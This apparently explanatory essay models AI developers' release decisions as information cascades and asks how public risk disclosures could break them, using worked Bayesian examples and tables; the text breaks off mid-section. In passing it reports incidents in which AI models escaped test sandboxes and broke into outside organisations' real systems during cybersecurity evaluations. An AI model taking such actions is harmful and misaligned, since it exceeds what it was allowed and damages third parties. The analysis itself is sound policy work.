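# Can public disclosures stop AI developers from following each other's releases?

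## Information cascades and how AI releases could form one

In an information cascade, people who can see one another's choices all do the same thing regardless of their own evidence, because the earlier choices outweigh it. Economists worked out the theory in the early 1990s and have since applied it to investors, voters and doctors, among others. Cascades are fragile, which matters for AI policy because a fairly weak piece of public news can make people use their own evidence again.

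Developers of advanced AI also watch one another's decisions to release new models. If they take those releases as a sign that the risk is acceptable, news about AI risk that reaches all of them at once might change what they do. A lot of such news came out in 2026, but most releases went ahead anyway.

### A hundred diners and two restaurants

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the standard everyday example. Two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B, are next to each other, and everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be the better one, 51 percent against 49. A hundred people arrive one after another. Each has a private hint about which restaurant is better, such as a friend's remark. The hints are equally reliable, and any of them may be wrong. Each person sees where the earlier ones went but not what hints they had. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the person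 whose hint favours A arrives first.

The first diner goes to A. The second diner has a hint for B, but she can work out that the first diner's hint was for A. The two hints are equally good, so they cancel out, leaving only the 51 percent chance that A is better, and she goes to A too. Because she would have gone there with either hint, her choice gives the third diner no new information. The third diner is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after, and all hundred end up at A. Nobody has made a mistake in reasoning. Yet if each hint had a 60 percent chance of being right and the diners had pooled them, the odds in favour of B would have been more than a hundred million billion to one.

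*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a person as being in an information cascade when her best choice is the same whatever her private evidence is. Cascades form because people see each other's actions but not the evidence behind them. If they could also see the evidence, it would accumulate, and those who chose later would almost certainly choose well.

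The example also shows why cascades are fragile. The crowd in A rests on only the first diner's hint. Suppose a food critic no better informed than any one diner publicly recommends B. That recommendation cancels the first diner's hint, so the next person in line follows her own. This reopens the cascade, meaning that choices depend on private evidence again. It doesn't send everyone to B, since a newcomer with a hint for A still goes to A.

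### Other reasons to do what everyone else does

Economists use the word "herd" loosely, and Banerjee's "herd behavior" is what later writers call a cascade. Here a herd is any group of actors who do the same thing, and a cascade is one possible reason they do. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, describe two more. In a bank run, a depositor who thinks the bank is basically sound may still have to join the queue, because the last people in it can end up with nothing. And a manager who makes a bad investment can blame the market if everybody else made it too, but looks incompetent if nobody else did. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, add "spurious herding", which involves no imitation. When interest rates suddenly rise, for example, many investors sell shares at the same time because they are all reacting to the same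 public news, not to each other.

AI developers could herd in any of these ways. They use similar methods and read the same research, so they may reach similar conclusions independently. An executive may also find a harmful release easier to defend if every rival has made a similar one.

Competitive pressure, the counterpart of the bank run, is the loss a developer expects if it waits while rivals release, apart from anything it learns from them. Its strength depends on the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models developers trading safety against speed, and finds that under most assumptions a race is at least as dangerous, and often more dangerous, when small leads count for more. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms deploy too early to get in first, but can also make them wait and let rivals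 do the experimenting.

Competitive pressure and a cascade are easy to confuse because in both cases a rival's release makes a developer more willing to release. Suppose a developer learns that its rival ran no safety tests. The rival's release would no longer be evidence about risk, so a cascade based on it would end. The competitive pressure would not change, because customers would still switch to the rival's model. Disclosures about risk can therefore change what developers believe, but they may do little about what developers lose by waiting.

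### What a developer could infer from a rival's release

Most of the evidence about a new model's risk stays inside the company that built it. Before a release, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also collect logs, records of near misses and staff opinions. Here, private evidence means whatever a developer knows about the risk of its own models and has not published. It corresponds to the diner's hint, and economists call it a private signal. A developer can have a lot of it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs of the company's Claude models, which covered only the cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet.

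The secrecy is an old problem. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the language model GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that keeping results private makes it harder to coordinate releases. Before announcing GPT-2, the company did not know whether or how soon other labs would publish something similar. Some of the secrecy has a safety rationale. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) advises caution about sharing results with competitors, since a developer that learns it is behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* cites several sources for the claim that leading labs keep some safety research internal, but its author is much less sure of their motives.

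Telling rivals about a danger may not work anyway, since a warning is easier to fake than a release. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing labs that each hold private evidence of danger, and assumes that a lab will not act on a rival's warning if it suspects the rival of exaggerating the risk.

Suppose a developer's tests on a new model come back worrying but inconclusive. While its staff argue about the results, a rival releases a model of about the same ability. Nobody outside the rival can see its test results, but it presumably ran tests, and it has a reputation to lose. The developer concludes that the rival's results must have been good enough, gives its own results less weight, and releases its model. A third developer with worrying results now sees two releases. Even if it realises that the second release adds no evidence to the first, it is in the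 same position as the developer before it, so it releases too. This would be a deployment cascade, an information cascade in which AI developers take rivals' releases as evidence that releasing is safe enough.

The diners were all choosing between the same two restaurants, but each developer releases its own model. A rival's release is therefore evidence about a developer's own model only to the extent that the two models share the same dangers. Similar training methods make that plausible for some risks, but a safeguard that works on one model may fail on another.

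Who releases first also matters. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers several actors who could each launch the same initiative and who all want the common good. If each follows its own judgment, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, because one optimist is enough to launch it. By that logic, the first developer to release is probably the one that sees the least risk, and the others should discount its decision. By contrast, in a 1993 model that Devenow and Welch mention, actors can choose when to move, the one with the most precise information moves first, and a cascade follows immediately. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the leading developers release first because they know more or because they worry less, and outsiders can't easily tell.

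A rival may also not have looked closely at its own evidence. Anthropic's review found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations during tests. The earliest dated from April 2026, but Anthropic learned of them only in late July. Anyone who assumed that Anthropic had reviewed its test records before a release in the months between would have given that release too much weight.

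Developers can do more than release a model or hold it back. They can give it to a few customers first, add safeguards or wait a month. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that finer-grained choices usually reveal more of the evidence behind them, which makes wrong cascades less likely, though they note exceptions. Rivals therefore learn more from a cautious, limited release than from a simple decision to release or not.

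### A hypothesis that nobody has measured

A deployment cascade is a hypothesis about how developers reason. Nobody has measured one, and it would be hard to do.

Research on finance shows why cascades are hard to identify. Researchers have records of many trades (Devenow and Welch cite a study of 274 mutual funds), and they can try to subtract the effect of public news. But Bikhchandani and Sharma argue that what remains could still come from cascades, worries about reputation or the way managers are paid. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need data on what investors expected. For AI releases, they would need a developer's own estimates of the risk before and after a rival's release, and some idea of what the developer would have done if the rival had waited. Outsiders normally see only the release. There are also only a handful of leading developers, so even good data would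 be limited.

Developers' published rules do not settle whether they treat a rival's release as evidence of safety. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen safety frameworks (rules on which test results require which safeguards or a halt) compare a model's risk with that of rivals' models. Where those developers give a reason, they say that another risky model adds little risk once a rival's is already out. This is different from concluding that a model is safe because a rival released one.

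What outsiders can observe is how developers behave when news about risk arrives.

### Four kinds of disclosure and four responses

A public disclosure is news about AI risk that all developers see and know the others see. Because each developer knows its rivals have seen the same news, it also knows they may be reconsidering their releases.

Disclosures come in four kinds, which can overlap. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or does something its developer did not authorise, in public use or in testing. A published dangerous-capability result is a finding by a developer or an outside tester about the serious harm a model could help cause. An insider revelation is a statement about a developer's risks or conduct from someone with inside knowledge, such as an employee or an outside evaluator with special access. A government warning is a public authority's statement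 or order that treats a model or a practice as dangerous. Anthropic's three break-ins happened during capability tests, but they count as an incident because the news was what the models did to real organisations.

The later cases use a scale of four things a rival can do in response, from weak to strong:

1. It re-examines its own records.
2. It publishes what it finds.
3. It changes its safeguards.
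4. It delays or cancels training or a release.

The scale ranks responses roughly by how much they demand of the developer, not by how well the disclosure disrupted a cascade. One would expect a developer to re-examine its own records once its private evidence starts to affect its decisions again. If it finds nothing alarming and releases on schedule, the disclosure has disrupted the cascade without delaying anything. A developer can also re-examine its records without telling anyone, so the public record surely undercounts this response.

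Anthropic's review illustrates the first three steps of the scale. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It said the search was a response to OpenAI's disclosure, a link that companies rarely state. On July 30 it reported three incidents and promised to monitor its tests more closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. After finding it, the company extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The July report announced no delay to training or to any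 release, so the halt to testing is not evidence that Anthropic held back a model.

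## How much public news is needed to break a cascade

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to re-examine its own records. Whether such news should also change what a developer releases depends on how strong it is compared with what the developer has already inferred from its rivals. For a simple cascade, this can be calculated by hand. Fairly weak news is enough to reopen the cascade, but it takes much stronger news to make every developer hold back.

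Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced the model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), published the same year as Banerjee's restaurant example. They wanted to explain why people conform and why mass behaviour so often changes direction after a small shock.

### The model

In the original, people in a queue decide whether to adopt some behaviour, such as planting a new crop. Here, AI developers decide whether to release a model. Models of the current kind are either acceptably safe or not. No developer knows which, and the two possibilities are equally likely before anyone acts.

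Each developer has one piece of private evidence, either good or bad. Its accuracy is p, meaning that it is good with probability p if the models are safe and bad with probability p if they are unsafe. Errors are independent across developers. The developers take turns deciding in a fixed order. Each sees what the earlier ones did but not their evidence, and releases if it puts the probability of safety above its release bar.

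To combine the evidence they use Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of safety are the probability that the models are safe divided by the probability that they aren't. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a probability of 0.7 means odds of 7/3. New evidence multiplies the odds by a factor:

new odds = old odds × (probability of this evidence if safe ÷ probability of this evidence if unsafe)

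To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

Let p be 0.7 and the release bar 0.5. Good evidence then multiplies the odds by 7/3 (0.7/0.3), and bad evidence multiplies them by 3/7. A developer that ends up at exactly 0.5 follows its own evidence. Real developers would presumably want much better than even chances before releasing, but the low bar keeps the numbers simple.

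### Two releases count for as much as a hundred

Say the first developer has good evidence. Its odds go from 1 to 7/3, a probability of 0.70, and it releases.

The second developer knows that the first would have held back with bad evidence, so it counts the release as one piece of good evidence. If its own evidence is bad, the two pieces cancel, and it follows its own evidence and holds back. If its own evidence is good, the odds of safety are 7/3 × 7/3, or 49/9, and it releases. The second release therefore reveals the second developer's evidence too. An outsider who has seen only the two releases puts the probability of safety, or the public belief, at 0.845.

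The third developer's evidence is bad. Its odds are 49/9 × 3/7, which is 7/3 again, so it still puts the probability that the models are safe at 0.70, and it releases. With good evidence, it would have put the probability at 0.93 and also released. Other developers therefore can't infer its evidence from its release, and the fourth developer is in the same position as the third. After a hundred more releases, the public belief is still 0.845, which leaves a 15.5 percent chance that everyone is releasing unsafe models.

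Cascades like this start early. With p at 0.7, the first two developers' evidence agrees 58 percent of the time, which puts the third developer in a cascade, either of releasing or of holding back. After six developers the chance of a cascade is 93 percent, so one is likely even in an industry with only a handful of leading firms.

In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues call a general version of this limit the Two-Signal Principle. Under fairly broad conditions, people can learn no more from the whole history of others' choices than from about two of the strongest private signals. Public news as informative as two such signals can therefore offset what people infer from those choices.

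### Reopening takes much less than reversing

Suppose every developer sees bad news about the models. The news has accuracy q, defined in the same way as p, so it is bad with probability q if the models are unsafe and 1 − q if they are safe. Bad news then multiplies each developer's odds that the models are safe by (1 − q)/q.

The accuracy of news, q, measures how well it distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones, not how alarming it is. Bad news with an accuracy of 0.75 is three times as likely if the models are unsafe as if they are safe. If one developer's carelessness would have caused an incident whether or not the models were safe, the incident is weak evidence of a danger that all the models share, however much damage it did. Nobody has estimated q for a real AI disclosure, so the numbers here illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

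A developer with bad private evidence starts from odds of 7/3. The news brings it below the release bar if q is above 0.7, which means the news is even slightly more accurate than one developer's own evidence. A developer with good private evidence starts from odds of 343/27, or about 12.7 to 1, so the news brings it below the bar only if q is above about 0.93.

| Accuracy of the bad news | Developer with bad private evidence | Developer with good private evidence | Effect on the cascade |
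|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.61, releases | 0.89, releases | continues |
| 0.75 | 0.44, holds | 0.81, releases | reopens |
| 0.90 | 0.21, holds | 0.59, releases | reopens |
| 0.95 | 0.11, holds | 0.40, holds | reverses |

Public news with an accuracy between 0.7 and 0.93 breaks the cascade without reversing it. Even if the news is right nine times out of ten, a developer whose own evidence favors release is still willing to release.

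The thresholds rise with p, the accuracy of the developers' own tests. If p is 0.6, news with accuracy above 0.6 reopens the cascade and news above 0.77 reverses it. If p is 0.8, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.985. More accurate tests therefore make it harder for outside news to stop all the developers. A stricter release bar lowers both thresholds. With p at 0.7, raising the bar from 0.5 to 0.6 brings them down to 0.61 and 0.89.

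The amount of news needed also depends on the rule for ties. In the 1992 paper's example, an undecided person flips a coin. Two releases are then less convincing, because the second developer may have had bad evidence and released because of the coin flip. A third developer with bad evidence therefore puts the probability that releasing is right at only 0.57 instead of 0.70, so news much weaker than its own evidence can break the cascade. This is how Bikhchandani and colleagues reach their best-known result, that public news less informative than one person's private signal can break a long-lasting cascade. With the tie rule used here, the news has to be about as informative as one private signal. Under either rule, the threshold is the same after a hundred releases as it was for the third developer.

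### A reopened cascade can go straight back to releasing

After moderately bad news, the most likely outcome in the example is that releases continue.

News with an accuracy of 0.75 lowers the public belief from 0.845 to 0.64. The next developer then uses its own evidence, which has a 56 percent chance of being good. If the evidence is good, the developer releases, and because its choice carries information again, the public belief rises to 0.81. The developer after that will release even with bad evidence, so a single release is enough to restore the cascade. A cascade of holding back needs two holds in a row from the same starting point. Across all possible sequences, the developers end up in a new release cascade 71 percent of the time.

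That might be the right outcome, since the models may be safe. But if they are unsafe, the developers still return to a release cascade 38 percent of the time.

With stronger news, at an accuracy of 0.9, the public belief drops to 0.38. One hold is then enough to start a cascade of holding back, while restoring the release cascade takes two releases in a row. The developers return to releasing only about 30 percent of the time. The tipping point is an accuracy of 0.845, where the news exactly offsets the first two releases.

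A release soon after a disclosure is therefore poor evidence that the disclosure had no effect. A developer's decision to hold back a model is more informative, because in an unbroken release cascade every developer releases regardless of its own evidence. Even one developer holding back after the disclosure suggests that the cascade has broken. But developers also delay models for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a shortage of chips, so an outsider would want to know the reason for the delay.

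One piece of news also can't guarantee that developers get the right answer in the end. Chen (2026) points out in *Herding with Multiple States* that in the standard model with two states, if people could settle on the wrong choice before the news, they still can afterwards, as long as the news leaves some doubt. This doesn't always hold with three or more states. Chen constructs an example in which one disclosure could move people out of a cascade and into a position from which they almost always learn the right action. Danger from AI probably comes in more than two kinds, so the example is a reason for caution about the two-state result. But it depends on rather special assumptions about the evidence, so it isn't much reason for optimism.

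### News before the first release

Public news can also do harm if it comes before anybody has acted. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove this with an example in which each person has a private signal that is bad, middling or good. Without public news, the first person adopts on a middling or good signal and rejects on a bad one, so the second person can infer from a rejection that the signal was bad. If a public announcement that is right only 51 percent of the time is unfavourable, it is just enough to make the first person reject on a middling signal too. The second person can then no longer tell a middling signal from a bad one. The nearly worthless announcement has deprived her of a useful clue, and her expected gain falls from 0.0425 to 0.0311, or by about a quarter.

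A simpler case from their 2021 review also applies to the AI example. Suppose a reassuring public report comes out before the first release, with an accuracy of 0.71, slightly better than any developer's own evidence. The first developer releases even if its own evidence is bad, and so does every developer after it. The whole industry is acting on the report alone, so it will be right 71 percent of the time. Without the report, a cascade would have formed on two matching pieces of private evidence and been right 84.5 percent of the time. The report therefore leaves later developers worse off, though not the first two. An alarming report of the same accuracy would have the same effect in the other direction, making every developer hold back.

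The 1992 paper uses oat bran as an example from public health. Early reports that it lowers cholesterol made it suddenly popular, a new study contradicted them and ended the fad, and a later one found that it was moderately effective after all. The authors doubt that health authorities should always rush to publish uncertain findings, although publicizing strong evidence, such as that on smoking, is likely to help everyone. In AI, this concern would apply most to a new kind of model or capability, where no developer has yet committed itself. An early verdict based on thin evidence, even a cautious one, could then discourage developers from relying on their own tests.

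### News during a cascade, and repeated news

This objection no longer applies once a cascade has begun. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if everyone's private signals are equally accurate, everyone in the cascade welcomes public news. Their choices no longer convey any information, so the news adds information without crowding any out. A weak announcement that would have been harmful before the first release would at worst have no effect at this stage.

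Their field evidence for fragility is suggestive at most. Iowa farmers interviewed about hybrid corn had waited nine years on average between first hearing of it and planting it. The authors think it likely that further information about its effectiveness ended a cascade of not adopting, but they don't identify the information. In a New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers using a hybrid seed that tripled their yield rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949, after the villagers decided that the corn tasted worse. They learned this by eating the corn, which is much more direct evidence than an announcement.

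Several pieces of news can also reopen a cascade together when none would alone. In the AI example, bad news with an accuracy of 0.65 leaves a developer with bad evidence at 0.56, so it still releases. A second, independent piece of equally accurate bad news lowers that to 0.40, and it holds. Reversing the cascade with news of accuracy 0.75 would take three independent pieces, all bad, before anyone else acts. The hard part is getting independent news. Ten articles about one break-in are one piece of news, and two evaluators who use the same flawed test are not much better than one.

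The 1992 paper proves that people eventually settle on the right choice if there is always some chance of fresh public news before the next decision. Because "eventually" may be a long time, the paper also gives a numerical example. When private signals are 75 percent accurate and there is no public news, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time. This rises to 86 percent with one public signal per thousand people, on average, and to 98 percent with ten.

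These figures may be too encouraging for AI, because they come from a queue of a thousand and there are few leading AI developers. Most of them may have released before the evidence adds up. However, they release new models repeatedly, and in 2026 they had far more than ten disclosures per thousand releases to learn from. The theorem also requires each piece of news to be independent and equally accurate, and AI disclosures are neither.

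Fresh evidence can also come from developers that ignore their rivals. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) calculate how many people in a group need to act on their private signals alone. If only a few ever do, the group can remain stuck in a wrong cascade. If a fixed share always do, some of them will keep making avoidable mistakes. The best compromise is for people to act alone less often as the queue of decision-makers grows. When private signals are right 70% of the time, their formula has roughly the first two dozen people all acting alone. The formula is meant only for very long queues, so one shouldn't treat it as a rule for five or six companies, but it gives some idea of how much independent judgment a group needs before copying becomes safe.

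### What makes cascades fragile

Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a cascade to the hero's car in an action film, teetering at the edge of a cliff after a chase. A cascade is this precarious because people stop adding information as soon as the crowd's evidence outweighs their own. This argument depends mainly on a few assumptions, and AI developers meet some of them better than others.

One assumption is that everyone's private evidence is limited and about equally good. A late developer with much better evidence can break the cascade without any public news. In the example, a developer whose accuracy is above 0.845 will trust a bad result over all the earlier releases. If its rivals know how good its tests are, its decision to hold is strong public news. Peres and colleagues also note that wrong cascades don't form in models where private signals can occasionally be overwhelmingly strong.

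The developers must also understand how little information a cascade contains. *Management Fads, Pedagogies and Soft Technologies*, a theoretical paper on how such practices spread, departs from the standard theory by assuming that people don't realise this. In its model, a bit of public news shifts behaviour only a bit. Suppose a developer with bad evidence has seen ten releases and takes them for ten independent pieces of good evidence. Its odds of safety are then about 2,050 to 1, and the news would need an accuracy of more than 0.9995 to change its mind. If the developer realised that only the first two releases were informative, that threshold would fall to 0.7. A company's safety team may well see the difference, but its executives may not when they look at a market full of comparable products.

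For a cascade to be fragile, a developer must also lose nothing by acting differently from its rivals. The 1992 paper contrasts cascades with conformity caused by sanctions or by the benefits of doing the same thing. That kind of conformity becomes more robust as more people join in. Ten more releases may well increase competitive pressure, even though they would not strengthen a cascade. In the example, a developer under heavy pressure will accept a lower release bar.

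A cascade can also break because the underlying question changes, as it often does for AI. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the mere possibility of change can be enough. In their example, the right choice changes with a probability of 5 percent after the hundredth person, but behaviour switches at least 9.35 percent of the time, because people who know that their cascade rests on little information are quick to doubt it. For the AI developers above, with p at 0.7, the cascade breaks by itself if a new generation of models brings at least a 42 percent chance that safety has become an open question again, with even odds. That chance seems too high for a modest upgrade, but it might not be for a model with a new kind of capability. Developers would then give much less weight to rivals' earlier releases, even if no bad news had come out.

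Finally, somebody has to produce the news, which simply arrives in the 1992 model. In *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025), people can pay for a public test that can prove one state but not the other, much as a safety test can prove a danger but not its absence. They pay if the result could change their own decision or if they want the credit for a discovery. Because testing always costs something, they make only a finite number of attempts and may stop before finding something that is there. An unsuccessful test can even strengthen the suspicion that led to it. Similarly, a developer that announces an expensive search for a particular danger and finds nothing also reveals to its rivals that it had some reason to look.

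## When public news leaves a cascade intact or speeds a race

The developers in the worked example care only about whether the models are safe. They all have the same standard for release, know how little the later releases reveal, and believe bad news. Real developers probably differ from them on every point. When these assumptions fail, news that would have broken the cascade may leave it intact, and some kinds of news can make developers hurry.

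### Pressure lowers the release bar

A developer's release bar depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose that releasing safe models is worth 1 to the developer, releasing unsafe ones costs it 1, and waiting costs nothing. It should then release whenever safety is more likely than not, which gives the bar of 0.5 used so far. Now suppose that competitive pressure makes waiting cost it an amount c. Releasing is better than waiting if

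probability of safety − probability of danger > −c

and the bar is therefore (1 − c)/2. A loss of 0.6 lowers it to 0.2.

Suppose this pressure begins after the first two developers have released under the old threshold, revealing that their evidence was good. The third developer has bad evidence but still puts the probability of safety at 0.70, or odds of 7/3. To stop its release, public news must now bring those odds below 1/4. The news needs an accuracy of about 0.90 to do this, whereas 0.70 was enough before.

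| Loss from waiting | Release bar | Accuracy needed to reopen the cascade | Accuracy needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If a developer would lose as much by waiting as by releasing an unsafe model, its bar for release is zero and no news about risk can change its decision. The bar depends only on the developer's own losses, so it is already low when most of the harm would fall on other people.

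The news still changes what the developer believes. News with an accuracy of 0.75 lowers the third developer's estimate from 0.70 to 0.44, but the developer releases anyway. Its executives could sincerely say they are more worried than before and still release on schedule.

The timing of the pressure also matters. If the bar had been 0.2 from the start and everyone had known it, the first developer would have released even with bad evidence, which would have lowered its estimate that the models were safe only to 0.30. Neither its release nor any later one would have revealed anything about safety. The odds based on past releases would therefore have stayed even, and bad news with an accuracy of 0.63 would have been enough to stop a developer with bad evidence. Pressure therefore makes a run of releases hardest to stop when it builds after early releases have made the models look safe.

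A delay unrelated to risk would help distinguish competitive pressure from a cascade. If a chip shortage holds up one developer, its rivals learn nothing about safety, but they now lose less by waiting. If they then take longer over their own releases, they had been releasing under pressure. In a pure cascade, they would keep releasing at the same pace.

### Counting every release as new evidence

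A rational observer who sees a hundred diners choose the same restaurant may infer only two private hints from their choices. Observers in Eyster and Rabin's (2010) model infer a hundred, because they understand that each diner had a hint but overlook that diners also copied those before them.

This mistake made news almost useless in the earlier example of ten releases, but it also weakens the effect of news after fewer releases. A developer that has bad evidence and makes this mistake would need news with an accuracy of 0.84 after three releases and 0.97 after five.

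Eyster and Rabin show that the mistake does harm even where cascades can't form. In their main model, private signals can be of any strength and each person's action reveals exactly what she believes, so rational people always learn the truth eventually. Naive people may not, because they count the early signals repeatedly. The third person counts the first person's signal twice, the fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. In the paper's simulation, about 11 percent of naive groups became certain of the wrong answer, and a naive tenth person was more than fifty times as likely as a rational one to give the right answer a chance of 5 percent or less.

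People can make the same error about a product launch. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe a consumer who assumes that everyone who buys a popular new product independently judged it to be good.

If developers published their risk estimates, outsiders could check those estimates for this error. A rational developer's estimate stops changing once the cascade has begun, because the developer learns nothing from further releases, whereas a naive developer grows more confident with every release, even without other news. The two would also react differently to news about how rivals made their decisions. Suppose they learn that the last three of five developers ran no tests and followed the first two. A rational developer had already assumed that those three releases were uninformative, so it keeps its estimate, but a naive one loses most of its confidence. A disclosure about rivals' decisions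 could therefore sway naive developers even when a disclosure about danger had failed.

No one knows how common this error is among AI developers. Eyster and Rabin call their own version extreme and expect it to be wrong in important ways. People can also make the opposite error and greatly overestimate how much others copy. In a model by Bohren that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, such people never settle on an answer, because a few independent choices against the majority are enough to make them doubt the majority. Developers who made this error would overreact to news.

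### Rivals with different bars

So far, we have assumed that every developer knows what would lead a rival to release. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) drop this kind of assumption and let people want different things.

In the AI example, suppose half the developers have a bar of 0.5 and half have a bar of 0.2, and nobody can tell which is which. The lenient ones release at the start even with bad evidence. A developer whose bar is unknown then releases with probability 0.85 if the models are safe and 0.65 if they aren't, so its release multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.3, compared with 2.3 before. A strict developer with bad evidence now needs to see four releases in a row before it follows, and even then it is barely convinced. Bad news with an accuracy of 0.56 is enough to stop it, while stopping a lenient developer with bad evidence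 takes an accuracy of 0.83.

Different bars therefore make the cascade more fragile for some developers, whereas competitive pressure makes it less fragile. But after news between those two levels, strict developers with bad evidence will hold back while lenient ones go on releasing, and an outsider who looks only at the releases may conclude that the news failed. Developers can misread releases too. A strict developer that mistakes two lenient rivals for strict ones will treat their releases as good evidence, although both might have released whatever their tests showed.

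Rivals can also misread a decision to hold back. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss work by Callander and Hörner in which people differ in how good their information is, and someone who goes against the majority probably knows more than most. But if developers differ mainly in their bars for release, the one that holds back may just be more cautious, and rivals will see less reason to follow it. A developer that is unsure how good its rivals' tests are may also wrongly treat following their releases as the safe choice. In Chen's 2021 model, described in the same review, people who dislike this kind of uncertainty stay in a cascade because they fear that those ahead of them were very well informed.

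Smith and Sørensen also found an outcome they call confounded learning, in which people go on making different choices forever and the record of those choices doesn't settle the question for anyone. Suppose half of AI developers release when they think the models are safe, and the other half release when they think the models are dangerous, so that defenders of computer systems can prepare. A release is then equally likely whether or not the models are safe, so if outsiders can't tell the motives apart, no one learns anything from the releases, however many there are. Bad news with an accuracy above 0.7 then makes every developer of the first kind hold back and every developer of the second kind release.

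The second motive is plausible. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a lab that decides when attackers and defenders get a new AI model that can find software flaws. Attackers need only a working exploit, but defenders have to write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. If both sides get the model at once, defenders gain nothing and may end up worse off. A period of exclusive access gives defenders a head start, and in the paper's simulations it is also the best option for the lab. A developer that took this approach would respond to an alarming test result by giving selected customers early access, and rivals should then take the limited release as a sign of danger.

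Developers may respond differently to the same news because they set different bars for release. If so, the same developers should hold back repeatedly, and their published safety frameworks should give some idea of which ones. If the news has instead reopened a cascade, each developer's response depends on its evidence about the model at hand, so the developers that hold back should change from one generation of models to the next.

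### News that somebody chose to publish

Most news about AI risk comes from someone who could have kept quiet, often the developer itself.

Rivals should discount good news when a developer can choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs three independent tests, each as accurate as the private evidence in the worked example, and publishes only the best result. It will have a good result to publish 97 percent of the time if the models are safe and 66 percent of the time if they aren't. Its announcement therefore multiplies the odds of safety by about 1.5, compared with 2.3 for a good result from a single test that it had to publish. With ten tests to choose from, the factor falls to 1.03, so the announcement provides almost no evidence of safety.

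Silence can be informative for the same reason, if rivals are fairly sure that a developer has a result to disclose. Suppose they think there is an 80 percent chance that it has one test result, and expect it to publish only a good one. Its silence then multiplies their odds of safety by 0.58, close to the 0.43 for an admitted bad result. If they think the chance is only 20 percent, the factor is 0.91, so silence barely changes their odds.

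In a cascade, rivals may have good reason to doubt that anyone ran tests. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that in the simplest model, if a test costs anything, nobody after the first person pays for one, because the result couldn't change their decision. The third developer in the worked example will release whatever a test shows, so it has no reason to pay for one. Bad public news with an accuracy of 0.75 makes a test worth paying for again. Because developers may have skipped tests during the cascade, there may at first be no private evidence to draw on when it reopens, and new spending on tests could be the earliest sign that the news has had an effect.

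Bad news that a developer publishes about itself is easier to believe, because developers usually have reasons to hide such news. The exception, as in the early-warning model, is when rivals suspect the developer of exaggerating to slow them down.

Rivals may find it easier to trust something they can check. *Taking the Road Less Traveled* (Cao and Hirshleifer, 2002) makes this point about conversation, where the results of a past choice are objective and measurable but the private reasons for it are hard to verify or state briefly. By this argument, a break-in that the victim confirms should influence rivals more than a developer's description of its own worries, even if the worries rest on better evidence.

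Visible results don't always correct a wrong cascade. In one of Cao and Hirshleifer's examples, people choose between a project that certainly pays 1 and another that pays either 0 or 2. If the first person has a bad signal about the uncertain project, she picks the safe one, and so does everyone after her. They all see that it pays 1, but nobody finds out whether the other would have paid 2. If AI developers all hold back a model, they likewise don't find out whether releasing it would have been safe, because an unreleased model produces no public record of incidents or of safe use. A release cascade does produce experience, although a rare or slow harm may not show up before the next few releases.

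Private conversation between developers may not solve the problem either. In Cao and Hirshleifer's model, each person can ask the one before her to share everything he knows. If asking takes even a little effort, people eventually stop asking and just copy.

One could detect this kind of discounting by comparing how rivals respond to similar findings from different sources. If they respond to an outside evaluator's result, which the developer could not suppress, but not to an equally alarming one from the developer, they are reacting to who chose to publish. Another check is whether rivals notice when a developer quietly drops a test from its usual report, as they should if they draw conclusions from silence.

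### News about what the others will do

After a public disclosure, each developer also knows what its rivals have just learned. If a developer's best choice depends on what its rivals do, this knowledge may matter more than the news itself.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, give the standard model. Each person picks a number and wants it to be close to the truth and also close to the numbers that others pick. The weight on matching the others is r, between 0 and 1. Everyone sees one public signal and has a private signal of her own. Precision is a measure of how little error a signal contains (one divided by the variance of the error). In equilibrium, the weight that each person gives to the public signal is

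public precision ÷ (public precision + (1 − r) × private precision)

If the public and private signals are equally precise and nobody cares about matching others (r = 0), the public signal gets half the weight, which is what its precision justifies. Its weight rises to two thirds when r is 0.5 and to five sixths when r is 0.8.

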